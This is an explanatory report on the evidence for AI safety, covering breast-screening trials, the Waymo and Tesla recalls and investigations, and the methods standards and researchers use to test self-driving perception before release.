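The strongest evidence for diagnostic AI comes from prospective studies, the largest of which are in breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening or screening with AI. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the standard group. In the AI group, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas. Screening with AI found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the standard group, and reduced the number of readings by 44 per cent.

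The final results, published in January 2026, also included interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds and which screening has often missed. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the standard group. This difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that AI screening was not worse by more than the margin set in advance. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without.

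A German study by Nora Eisemann and colleagues (2025) tested a different system on a larger scale, with 463,094 women at 12 screening sites. Radiologists who used AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and did not call back more women for further tests. The radiologists chose when to use the system, so this comparison is less reliable than a randomised one. However, the study covered more hospitals than MASAI, which took place in one region of Sweden.

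Even the first Epic model helped patients in one hospital. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues at MetroHealth randomly assigned 598 emergency patients to standard care or to care in which the model's alert also went to a pharmacist. The median time to the first antibiotic fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients in the alert group spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. A model that performed poorly elsewhere can still be useful where its alerts reach someone who can act on them quickly.

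None of these studies had enough rare cases to measure performance on them. MASAI had the most cancers of the randomised trials, with 420 in the AI group, found at screening or later. A type that makes up 1 per cent of breast cancers would account for about four of them. If screening with AI had caught all four, the true miss rate for that type could still be as high as 53 per cent. A trial would need about 80 cases of such a type in each group, and therefore about a million women in each, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 80 to 60 per cent.

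The trials also tested radiologists working with AI, so a radiologist could correct some of the model's errors on unusual images. This protection would be weaker if a hospital later let the model clear mammograms by itself, or if radiologists came to rely on it more. The average benefit is a good reason for a hospital to adopt AI in breast screening, provided that a radiologist still reads every image. It is much weaker evidence that AI will help at a hospital whose scanners differ from those in the trials, or help a woman with a rare type of tumour.

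## Incident reports and recalls in automated driving

Medical trials rarely include enough unusual patients to measure how a model handles them, but a robotaxi fleet drives millions of miles a month and constantly encounters unusual situations. Some of its failures end up in public records. US law requires manufacturers to report safety defects to NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, and to correct them through recalls. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed at least five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. These changed the software or the conditions in which the cars may drive, so the cars did not have to return to a workshop.

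### What the records contain

The manufacturer writes the recall filing, which gives the number of vehicles, the share with the defect, a description of the defect and its dangers, the events that led to the recall, and the remedy. In its first three filings, Waymo put the share at 100 per cent. That percentage would show how many cars are dangerous if the defect were a bad batch of brake hoses, but it doesn't show how often a car fails when every car runs the same software. Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank all three times, although two of the filings explain the cause in the description of the defect.

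An NHTSA investigation usually starts with a preliminary evaluation. The agency can upgrade this to an engineering analysis, which often precedes a recall, and it can open a recall query to check whether a remedy worked. Opening any of these is not a finding of fault. When NHTSA began to investigate Waymo's behaviour around school buses in October 2025, it described a single incident in its opening document. It reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles and was adding about 2 million a week.

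NHTSA then adds questions to the file, and others add evidence. For example, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had stopped driving during the hours when pupils travel, as the Austin, Texas, school district had requested. An investigation can also concern judgement rather than detection. After a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, NHTSA began examining whether the car had been cautious enough for a school area at drop-off time.

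These records are not a random sample of failures. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, the school-bus investigation followed a media report, and an Atlanta television station had broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around a bus. Many later reports came from Austin, where at least some school buses carry cameras that film passing cars. A district without such cameras would have noticed few of these violations.

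The records also tend to omit how often the cars met the same situation and behaved correctly. The Austin school district counted 19 times that Waymo's cars illegally passed a stopped school bus between the start of the 2025–26 school year and late November, an average of 1.5 a week. That is a failure rate of one in ten if the cars met 15 stopped buses a week in Austin, but one in a thousand if they met 1,500. Miles driven are a poor substitute for the number of encounters, because the cars drive nearly all of their miles with no stopped school bus in sight. If the Austin violations were the only ones in the country, dividing them by the fleet's 2 million weekly miles would give one per 1.3 million miles, but this would not show how often the cars failed when they met a stopped bus.

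Finally, outsiders depend on the manufacturer's explanation because they can't rerun its software on the recorded scene. Waymo also knows better than anyone else how often its cars fail, and it has a commercial interest in how the public understands those failures.

### A stopped school bus

The table lists Waymo's five recalls. The vehicle counts for the first three come from Waymo's filings, and those for the November recalls come from Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The last column is an interpretation, since Waymo doesn't classify its failures by kind of input.

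| Recall | Filed | Situation | Vehicles | Closest kind of difficult input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084 | December 2025 | Stopped school bus | 3,067 | Conflicting signals |
| 26E026 | May 2026 | Flooded lane on a faster road | 3,791 | Ambiguous input |
| 26E035 | June 2026 | Freeway construction zone | 3,871 | Rare combination, conflicting signals |
| 26E086 | November 2026 | Closed freeway lane | 4,488 | Rare combination, conflicting signals |
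| 26E087 | November 2026 | Police officer directing traffic, then hidden from view | 4,488 | Ambiguous input |

Waymo explains the school-bus failure in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. An August 2025 software release changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. The new software could wrongly classify a car that had slowed or stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus. The car then drove on to get out of the way while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

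The car had therefore detected the bus and begun to respond correctly, but it had conflicting signals. The flashing lights required it to stay stopped, while its prediction about the bus favored moving. The law determines which signal takes priority, as it does when a police officer overrides a traffic light. The remedy stopped the software from prioritizing the need to clear the way over the duty to stay stopped.

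The feature for priority vehicles had been in the software before August without causing this behaviour. It became dangerous only when Waymo changed the prediction method. All of the first 100 million miles came before that release, so they did not test the feature with the new method. An old version's safe miles are evidence of a new version's safety only to the extent that the two versions behave alike.

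The first known event was on 22 September 2025, when a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then drove on. Waymo's own monitoring detected it, and no police officer or camera operator had issued a citation. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events identified the behaviour behind them, and Waymo installed new software on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

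### Water on a fast road

Koopman used a flood as his example of an input far outside the development data, where a model has no basis for extrapolation. Waymo's flood recall involved a different failure, because the car detected the danger. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says that on 20 April 2026 an empty car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo defined the defect as slowing without stopping on higher-speed roads.

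The word "potentially" matters because the surface of the water can look much the same whether it is 10 centimetres or a metre deep. A sensor that detects only the surface cannot distinguish these cases, so the input is ambiguous. Driving through slowly is sensible in shallow water but dangerous in deep water. A safe response has to work in both cases, which means stopping or turning around before the water unless something else, such as another car driving through, shows how deep it is.

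The software would have passed a test of perception alone, because it detected the flood. To find this failure, a tester has to score what the car does next. The test would require the car to stop before any water it can't confirm is shallow.

Waymo doesn't explain why the speed of the road made a difference. One possible reason is that a faster car has to judge the water from farther away. A car on a wet road with a one-second reaction time needs about 37 metres to stop from 25 miles per hour and 84 metres from 40, according to the stopping-distance formula used in the stop-sign experiments. Stopping in a fast lane also risks a collision from behind, so a developer might reasonably have set a higher threshold for stopping there.

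On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain by adding weather restrictions and changing the maps so that its cars would avoid faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This interim remedy did not make the cars stop for floodwater, so safety on these roads depended on Waymo predicting where water would collect, which is hard in a sudden storm. NHTSA acknowledged the recall with the note "Remedy Not Supplied" and required Waymo to file an amended report once it had a final remedy. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, so the April restrictions seem not to have been enough.

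### Freeway construction zones

Waymo filed its construction-zone recall in June 2026 and amended it in July. The amended version, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists 13 cases in which cars entered closed parts of a freeway. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction on 18 May. Elliot Slade, a passenger in another incident that month, told CBS News that his car sped up despite construction signs and lights, with police in the distance.

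Construction zones, cones, signs and freeways are all common, but workers arrange the cones differently at each site, and a small difference in their position can determine whether a lane is open. As in Koopman's example of the hand-held stop sign, a model can recognise every object in the scene and still misread what they mean together.

Waymo attributes the Bay Area cases to software that wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. If the car didn't recognise the zone, training it on more varied examples of roadworks might help. If it did recognise the zone but drove in to avoid something else, developers have to change how it ranks dangers. The filing doesn't include how many of the seven cars had each fault, so outsiders can't judge whether the remedy matched the failures.

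The 13 cases happened on only three dates. Cars that run the same software and meet the same closure will often make the same mistake, so the cases may amount to only a few independent tests. Waymo's cars had a different kind of simultaneous failure in San Francisco, where they shut down during a power cut. Koopman had asked robotaxi companies to plan for that situation.

Waymo took its cars off freeways after the May incidents. It began to install new software on 16 June, resumed freeway service on 25 June and finished the installation on 29 June. The update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones and responding to emergency vehicles in them. It also gave these zones a higher priority and made cars slow down if they detected that they might be in one. Waymo added better information about planned roadworks and more help from remote staff.

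### Closed lanes and a hidden officer

Rivers reports from the November recall documents that Waymo's cars had another eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* gives the dates of the two that prompted California to act. On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction zone. The next day, a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic (a "traffic break"), and Rivers adds that it briefly used the shoulder.

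California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety but allowed them to continue on other roads. Waymo then suspended freeway service in other states too. When Rivers wrote on 30 November, the company was still working on a software remedy and keeping its cars off freeways.

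Waymo's other November recall concerned intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer before something blocked its view of them. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a post on a car-enthusiast site that summarises the filing, an officer signalled the car to stop on 8 May 2026, and it did. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

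If that account is right, the car at first correctly handled the conflict between the officer's instruction and the ordinary traffic rules, and the difficulty began when the officer disappeared from view. An image of the intersection at that moment is ambiguous, because it looks the same whether the officer is absent or hidden behind a lorry. Earlier images resolve the ambiguity, much as they do when a pedestrian passes behind an obstacle. The car needed a rule that an instruction to stop remains in force until someone cancels it. Waymo finished installing its update on 6 November, six months after the collision.

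### Whether the fixes held

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query to find out whether the school-bus remedy had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the query covers 2,895 cars and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had fully installed the remedy. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA had not published the total number of incidents. The agency had not reached a conclusion either.

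"Most" is hard to interpret without the total, because the periods before and after the remedy differ in length. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and nearly a year passed between then and the query. If there had been 40 incidents in the nine weeks and 60 in about 35 school weeks afterwards, most would have come after the remedy, but the rate would have fallen from 4.4 a week to 1.7, even though the fleet was growing. NHTSA's statement therefore shows that the cars continued to pass school buses, but not that the software change had no effect.

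The earliest evidence that the software update had not worked was weak. Austin ISD complained of five violations after a letter of 5 November 2025 in which Waymo said updates were in place. But Waymo only began installing them that day and finished on the 17th, so some of those cars may still have had the old software.

That explanation can't apply to a later case. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (National Transportation Safety Board, 2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, in clear weather and daylight. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

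Nothing in that account suggests that the car's software had determined that the car was blocking the bus. The original remedy may have removed the fault that Waymo identified, while a different fault led to the same violation. A recall addresses a particular cause, but the requirement to wait for a school bus applies regardless of the cause. A child crossing the road faces the same danger whether the software misjudged the bus or a person in another state misread a video. NHTSA's query is meant to establish what caused the later incidents.

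Waymo answers that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is reasonable evidence of progress. The 12 citations in its recall filing came within about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. At that rate, Waymo would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between the start of April and the query, so chance can't explain why it received none.

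Fewer citations don't necessarily mean fewer violations, however. Waymo's first known event didn't lead to a citation, and the school districts in Austin and Atlanta had documented 25 violations by the time the company reported 12 citations. A change in how the police or the districts enforce the law could also reduce the number of citations. A count of the stopped buses Waymo's cars met and how many they passed would be much better evidence, and Waymo could presumably get this from its driving records.

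The evidence on freeways is less favourable to Waymo. According to the DMV, as reported by CBS News, the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar incidents in May. Waymo attributes the closed-lane recall to "unusual circumstances", which may mean that the software now handles the cone arrangements it failed on in May but not some others. Nobody outside the company knows how many closed lanes the cars avoided over the summer, so the failure rate may have fallen.

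Waymo's repeated incidents bear on how many kinds of unexpected situations one repair can fix. Waymo corrected recognition, priorities and speed together, and added advance information about roadworks. Those changes evidently did not carry over to every closed freeway lane, because Waymo needed another recall five months later.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies on cameras and requires a driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. It includes software that is supposed to detect when poor visibility has degraded the camera images and warn the driver. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2024, after a Tesla using FSD struck and killed a pedestrian, and later upgraded it to an engineering analysis of 3,203,754 vehicles. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, the investigation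 covers nine incidents in conditions such as sun glare, fog and dust.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD did not detect the poor visibility, or did not warn the driver, until immediately before the crash. When NHTSA reviewed Tesla's answers, it found more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA called these "common roadway conditions", so the inputs were degraded but not rare.

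In each of these crashes, the cameras didn't show the vehicle ahead clearly enough, and the software meant to detect poor visibility failed to do so. These failures need not be independent, so they may coincide more often than a developer might hope. A kind of glare that hides a car and also passes the visibility check will cause both.

The system can then treat the road ahead as clear because it can't detect what is there. In the experiments, a detector missed 97 per cent of vehicles under heavy noise, so an empty result in that condition is weak evidence that the road is clear. The Tesla crashes suggest that the same mistake happens on real roads, though they don't show how often.

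Tesla improved its visibility check after the pedestrian's death, but a later analysis found that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes. It might not have prevented those three, since an earlier warning helps only if the driver has time to react. Nine crashes are also too few to estimate the update's general benefit. Even if they were a random sample, the result would be compatible with the update affecting anywhere from about 7 to 70 per cent of such crashes.

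The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from searching uniformly for crashes with FSD in use, and the agency thinks this may have led to under-reporting. Jalopnik argues that radar would have helped, but there is no comparison with similar cars that had radar. The nine crashes do show that a camera-only system depends heavily on recognising when its cameras are no longer reliable.

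### The dispute over "edge cases"

NHTSA wrote to all developers of driverless cars on 8 July 2026 after finding several cases in which automated vehicles drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances or firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency called the inability to handle such scenes a "functional insufficiency" and said the scenes were not rare or extreme "edge cases". It asked developers to prioritize the problem and to present their solutions at meetings by the end of the month.

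The international safety standard ISO 21448 uses the term "functional insufficiency" for a weakness in a system's specification or performance that can cause danger even when no part has broken. Waymo's school-bus failure is an example, since the sensors worked and the software did what its developers programmed it to do. Under this definition, the developer is responsible for specifying the right behaviour in the situation as well as for repairing defective parts.

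Emergency scenes can be rare for a single driver but common for a fleet. Suppose a car comes across one every 20,000 miles. A person who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet one every two years and might reasonably call it unusual. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week would meet 100 every week, so its operator can plan for them as routine events. Emergency scenes could still be scarce in the operator's training data, for instance if its test drivers took over whenever they saw flashing lights. The scenes would then be edge cases relative to the training data, even though the fleet meets them often.

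NHTSA's argument would be stronger if it relied less on frequency. A driver has to make way for an ambulance because blocking it is dangerous, even if it is the first one that driver has met in ten years. NHTSA notes in the letter that human drivers who block one face fines or jail. Like the recall filings, the letter doesn't give the number of scenes that automated cars handled correctly, so it establishes a pattern of failure but not a rate. Four months after the letter, a Waymo car tried to pass the highway patrol's traffic break, which gave the agency another case to consider.

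### Fewer crashes and repeated failures

Waymo's strongest defence is its crash record. NPR reported in December 2025 that, by the company's figures, Waymo's cars had 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities. A 91 per cent reduction means that Waymo's cars had 9 crashes with serious injuries for every 100 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. By autumn 2026, according to Rivers, Waymo claimed 95 per cent fewer serious crashes.

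NPR mentions outside analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI that support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* adds that Ars Technica attributed the vast majority of Waymo's reported crashes to human drivers. But fault is an incomplete measure of safety, because a robotaxi that brakes for no reason can contribute to a crash for which the driver behind is legally responsible.

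Insurance claims provide a partly separate check, since an injured person has a reason to make a claim however the company classifies the crash. In 2024, researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers over the same distance. With so few claims the estimate is uncertain, but the upper end of its 95 per cent confidence interval, about seven claims, is still 72 per cent below the human figure.

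Only very large differences in driving conditions between Waymo's cars and the human drivers could account for a 90 per cent reduction. There is much less evidence on deaths. At 2 million miles a week since July 2025, Waymo's total would have reached about 236 million by November 2026. Even if no one had died in those miles, the total would be less than the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires.

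The number of crashes can rise while the rate per mile falls. The Los Angeles Times reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road, but its analysis of federal data found that crashes per million miles were falling. If, for example, the cars drove four times as far and had three times as many crashes, the rate per mile would fall by a quarter.

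The lower crash rate is also compatible with the recalls, partly because most of the incidents behind them didn't involve a crash. Waymo reported no collisions in the school-bus or closed-lane cases. Passing a stopped school bus is the same mistake whether or not a child is crossing, but crash statistics record it only if the car hits someone.

A dangerous state can barely show in crash statistics even when it causes crashes. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles in a year and has 10 serious crashes, where human drivers would have 100. Its cars also illegally pass 500 stopped school buses, and one such pass in 1,000 hits a child. This adds an average of 0.5 crashes a year, which changes the reduction from 90 to 89.5 per cent. In about 61 per cent of years, no child would be hit, and the crash statistics would not reflect any of the 500 illegal passes.

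Waymo's record is therefore good evidence that replacing human drivers with its cars reduces injuries overall, but weak evidence that the cars are safe around school buses, because so little of the record comes from driving near them. A series of recalls doesn't show that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers.

Regulators can also remove just part of a system's operational design domain, as the California DMV did in its order. This preserves much of the benefit while the company works on the failure. However, some trips that would have used a freeway now use city streets, which have more junctions and pedestrians, so the order could increase some risks while reducing the danger to construction workers. The DMV also learned only through repeated failures on public roads that construction zones were a problem.

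A fair comparison with human drivers would also look at each state separately. In the January incident in Austin, five human drivers passed the same school bus as the Waymo car, four before it and one after. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed that its November 2025 update had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation. Neither one bus stop nor the overall crash rate is enough to show whether this is true. Cameras on school buses could record how many Waymo cars and human drivers met a stopped bus, and how many of each drove past.

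## Testing for difficult inputs before release

A developer can test how its cars behave at a stopped school bus before releasing them, instead of discovering failures later from bus-camera footage. It first declares the conditions the cars are designed for, called the operational design domain, such as city streets with limits up to 30 miles per hour, by day and night, in rain but not in snow. It then lists the situations that can arise in that domain, writes a requirement for each one and gathers evidence that the car meets it. Finally, it has to argue that whatever the list omits is rare or harmless enough to accept.

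Requirements need careful wording so that testers agree on which results satisfy them. Testers would disagree about "detect pedestrians reliably" in the state "pedestrian, night, rain", but they can test "stop before reaching a pedestrian who is standing in the lane". To meet this requirement at 30 miles per hour on wet asphalt, the car has to detect the pedestrian at least 50.7 metres away, about twice as far as on a dry road.

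A US government template, *Feature Description for Assessing Autonomous Vehicle Performance*, puts the domain, required behaviour, performance measures and test scenarios in one document, so a reader can spot any condition in the declared domain that has no test.

Since no list of states can be complete, Abrecht and colleagues suggest recording data in many real conditions, not only on test tracks or in simulators, so that the data include details nobody specified. For example, a recording of a wet street may well contain a pink shop sign reflected in a puddle, which no one would think to list.

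### Known and unknown scenarios

The safety standard ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the car handles them safely.

| | The car is safe | The car is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the developer | It stops for a pedestrian at a crossing in daylight | Tests show that it detects pedestrians too late in heavy rain |
| Unknown to the developer | It would pass a carnival float correctly, but nobody has tried | It would drive into a flooded underpass, and nobody has thought of testing this |

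A developer can deal with a known unsafe scenario by improving the car or by removing the condition from the operational design domain, but has to find unknown ones first. According to Abrecht and colleagues, the standard requires developers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and to monitor the cars after release in case their estimate of that risk was wrong or the world has changed. The estimate has to come from random driving, or from a log of how often new types of event still turn up, rather than from a list of tests.

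ISO 21448 also describes how a failure develops. A triggering condition exposes a weakness in the system, which leads to a wrong output and possibly to dangerous behaviour. In an example from Abrecht and colleagues, a car meets a sign that requires it to stop, but its network never trained on similar signs. If the network mistakes the sign for a different one that also requires a stop, the car still stops. A test of the network would record an error that a test of the car would not.

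The same wrong output can have different causes. A network might miss a stop sign because the design is new to it, or because someone has stuck a pattern on the sign that fools it. Training on more pictures of signs might fix the first fault but not the second, so a tester who records only "sign missed" doesn't know what to repair.

Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020. It focuses on the developer's argument that the vehicle is safe and sets no pass mark for driving performance. The developer must present this argument in a safety case that covers the whole vehicle, including its maintenance and operation, and an independent assessor must review it. The standard has long lists of topics that the safety case must address, which helps a team notice what it has forgotten. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that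 would reveal a false claim in the safety case. For example, if a developer claims that its cars illegally pass fewer than one stopped school bus in 10,000, two such passes in the first 100 encounters would refute the claim.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles and extends the process to the model and its data. Developers derive the model's requirements from the car's, specify what the data sets must contain and check that they contain it. For example, if the car had to stop for pedestrians on wet nights, the data sets would need enough varied images of wet nights. None of the three standards specifies how many tests are enough.

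### A gap in the icing tests

Aviation has worked this way for decades. To get approval for flight in icing conditions, a manufacturer has to show that its aircraft is safe throughout a defined range of temperatures, water contents and droplet sizes. The American range used to have a fatal omission, because it stopped at an average droplet diameter of 50 micrometres (0.05 mm).

On 31 October 1994, an ATR 72, a twin-propeller airliner approved for icing under those rules, flew through freezing drizzle near Roselawn, Indiana, with drops much larger than the rules covered. Ice built up on the wings behind the inflatable strips that break ice off their front edges. The crew lost control, and all 68 people on board died. The Federal Aviation Administration added larger drops to the certification rules in 2014.

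The icing list had only a few variables, all measurable, and still left out a deadly condition. Engineers could close that gap by extending a range upwards from 50 micrometres, but developers of perception models have no such scale for the ways people, poles and signs can be arranged.

### Sampling where failures are likely

Suppose a simulator draws each scene, such as the speeds of two cars and the gap between them, as often as it occurs in normal driving. If the system fails in one scene in 100,000, testers need about 10 million runs to get 100 failures, enough to estimate the failure probability to within about 10 per cent.

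Importance sampling draws the scenes from another distribution, q(x), in which dangerous scenes are more common. It then corrects for the change:

P(failure) ≈ (1 / n) · Σ failure(x) · p(x) / q(x)

Here n is the number of runs, and failure(x) is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. If q makes every failing scene 10,000 times as common, so that one run in ten fails, about 1,000 runs produce 100 failures. Each counts as 0.0001 of a failure, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or one in 100,000. With scenes sampled at their normal frequency, it would take about 10 million runs to produce 100 failures.

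The saving shrinks if the weights p(x)/q(x) differ widely. One more failure with a weight of 0.01 would count as much as the other 100 together and double the estimate.

Testers also have to find a good q. DNV uses a Gaussian process to locate the border between safe and unsafe scenes. This statistical model predicts the outcomes of untested scenes, estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, and updates both after each test.

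The estimate leaves out failures in any region that q never samples. For example, the car might also fail when a white lorry stands against a bright sky, which happens in one scene in 10,000. If q contains no such scenes, the estimate stays at one in 100,000 when the true figure is 11 in 100,000. The confidence interval would be narrow but would not contain the true figure.

As a safeguard, DNV draws some of the runs from p itself. This makes the estimate correct on average, but if 500 of the 1,000 runs come from p, the chance of seeing the lorry even once is only about 5 per cent. If it does appear, that run has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to about one in 500, some 18 times too high. A developer would have to investigate the new failure and sample around it before trusting the estimate.

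The result also depends on the assumed p. If drivers in a new city brake hard ten times as often as the developer assumed, the true failure probability could be ten times the estimate, however many simulations the developer ran. The developer can correct this fairly easily, without repeating the simulations, because p affects only the weights in the formula. A mistake in the simulator is worse because it makes the simulation results themselves unreliable.

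### Failure search and generated scenes

A developer who wants to find failures, but not estimate how common they are, can use a program to search for them. Unlike random testing, the program uses earlier results to choose the next test. It runs a scene, measures how close the car came to a collision and adjusts the settings to bring it closer. For example, if the gap is 12 metres when a pedestrian steps out after three seconds and 7 metres when the pedestrian steps out after four, the program tries five seconds next.

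Such a search needs a rule about which collisions count. Without one, it will soon place a pedestrian 5 metres in front of a car travelling at 30 miles per hour. The car covers more than 13 metres in one second of reaction time, so no driver could avoid that collision, and the result is useless to the developer.

People can also search real photographs for inputs that a model gets wrong. In 2023, Irena Gao and colleagues tested AdaVision, a tool that retrieves pictures from the web to match a user's written description of a group of images. The user marks the pictures that a vision model gets wrong, and the tool looks for more like them. Models failed two to three times as often on groups found this way as on groups found by automatic clustering, the method that missed the metal implants and joint disease in the arm and hand X-rays.

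Developers now automate more of this work. *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, describes a tool named Meteor that looks for failures in recorded drives and proposes an explanation, for example that the model attends too little to small, low obstacles that blend into the road. Meteor then searches the archive for similar scenes to check whether the weakness is systematic. If it is, another tool, Genario, generates artificial scenes that target the same weakness with different shapes, road layouts, weather and light.

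Mobileye says it doesn't use Meteor to look for "black swan" events, combinations so unusual that they are essentially unrepeatable. This is a sensible use of effort, but it doesn't address the part of the heavy tail that worries Koopman most, where each kind of surprise hardly ever happens twice. The company doesn't report how many failures it found, what share it repaired or the effect on crashes, so its account describes one developer's practice without showing how effective the method is.

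Tests by outsiders are simpler in design, but their results have been reported. For example, the NIST team's simulated stop-sign scenes exposed failures in conditions as ordinary as a parked ambulance on a clear day, without any adaptive search. In *Why Researchers Are Making Self-Driving Cars Run Over Elephants*, Prada (2026) reports that driving systems looked worse in an experiment with simulated elephants and cartoonish fake walls than in predictable evaluations. A car is unlikely to meet an elephant in Phoenix, but simulating one tests whether the car avoids a large obstacle that it can't identify.

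Generated scenes introduce their own errors. If a generator leaves out the requested child in 5 per cent of its images, a perfect detector will seem to miss 5 per cent of children. A generator trained on few images of floods may also produce water that looks nothing like a flooded road, and such errors tend to occur in the states where real examples are scarce. A generated scene also doesn't normally come with a known p(x), so testers can use it to prove that a failure exists, but they can't weight it and add it to an estimate of risk.

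### Proof for systems that see

A mathematical proof can cover scenes that no search would find, but it needs an exact statement of what the software should do. For a program that sorts a list, the statement is that the output contains the same items in increasing order. Nobody has a comparable definition of a pedestrian. A colour image of a million pixels consists of three million numbers from 0 to 255, and no known formula picks out the images that show a pedestrian, which is why engineers train a model to recognise them.

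Formal verification can prove narrower statements, such as that changing each pixel in one photograph of a pedestrian by a single brightness step never changes the model's answer. Such a proof covers a vast number of nearly identical images, but it doesn't cover the same pedestrian under an umbrella, because the umbrella changes many pixels by far more than one step.

A perception contract limits the error in the model's report, so engineers don't have to define a pedestrian in pixels. They then prove that the controller, which steers and brakes, keeps the car safe for every report within that limit. Suppose the car, which needs 50.7 metres to stop on a wet road, brakes once the reported distance to a stationary car ahead falls to 60 metres. It will stop in time if the reported distance never exceeds the true distance by more than 9.3 metres. If the model misses the stationary car altogether,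 it in effect reports an infinite distance and breaks the contract.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give the general definition. Let x be the true physical situation (positions, speeds and so on), e the environment, h(x, e) the model's report and M(x) the set of reports that the contract allows. R is a set of safe situations, g(y) is the controller's action on a report y, and f(x, g(y)) is the situation that follows. For every x in R and every e in a stated set of environments, two conditions must hold:

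- Conformance: h(x, e) is in M(x).
- Correctness: f(x, g(y)) is in R for every y in M(x).

If the car starts in R, it is still in R one step later and, by the same reasoning, at every step after that. Engineers can prove correctness mathematically because it involves only the controller and the car's motion, but in practice they check conformance on data because it involves the learned model and the weather.

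Miao and colleagues tried this approach on cruise control in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. One car followed another in 54 combinations of three lanes, three steering controllers and six weather conditions (clear weather and five levels of fog and rain). One network detected the car ahead and another detected the lane. When the simulator supplied perfect information instead, all 54 runs were safe. With the networks, the nine runs in clear weather were safe, but all 45 in fog and rain ended with a collision or the car outside its lane.

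The proposed correction uses another network, trained on about 5,000 pairs of reports and true situations, to estimate which situations could have produced the current report. The car then acts as if it were in the riskiest of them. If a report of 60 metres could mean anything from 45 to 65, the car behaves as if the distance were 45. This made 33 of the 45 unsafe runs safe and lengthened the journeys by an average of 2.8 per cent.

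Miao and colleagues also prove that the corrected car never leaves R if certain assumptions hold. One is that the controller is safe with perfect perception, which the 54 safe runs support. Another is that the estimated situations always include the true one, which was true for only 91.2 per cent of the test data. The researchers traced all 12 remaining failures to estimates that left out the true situation.

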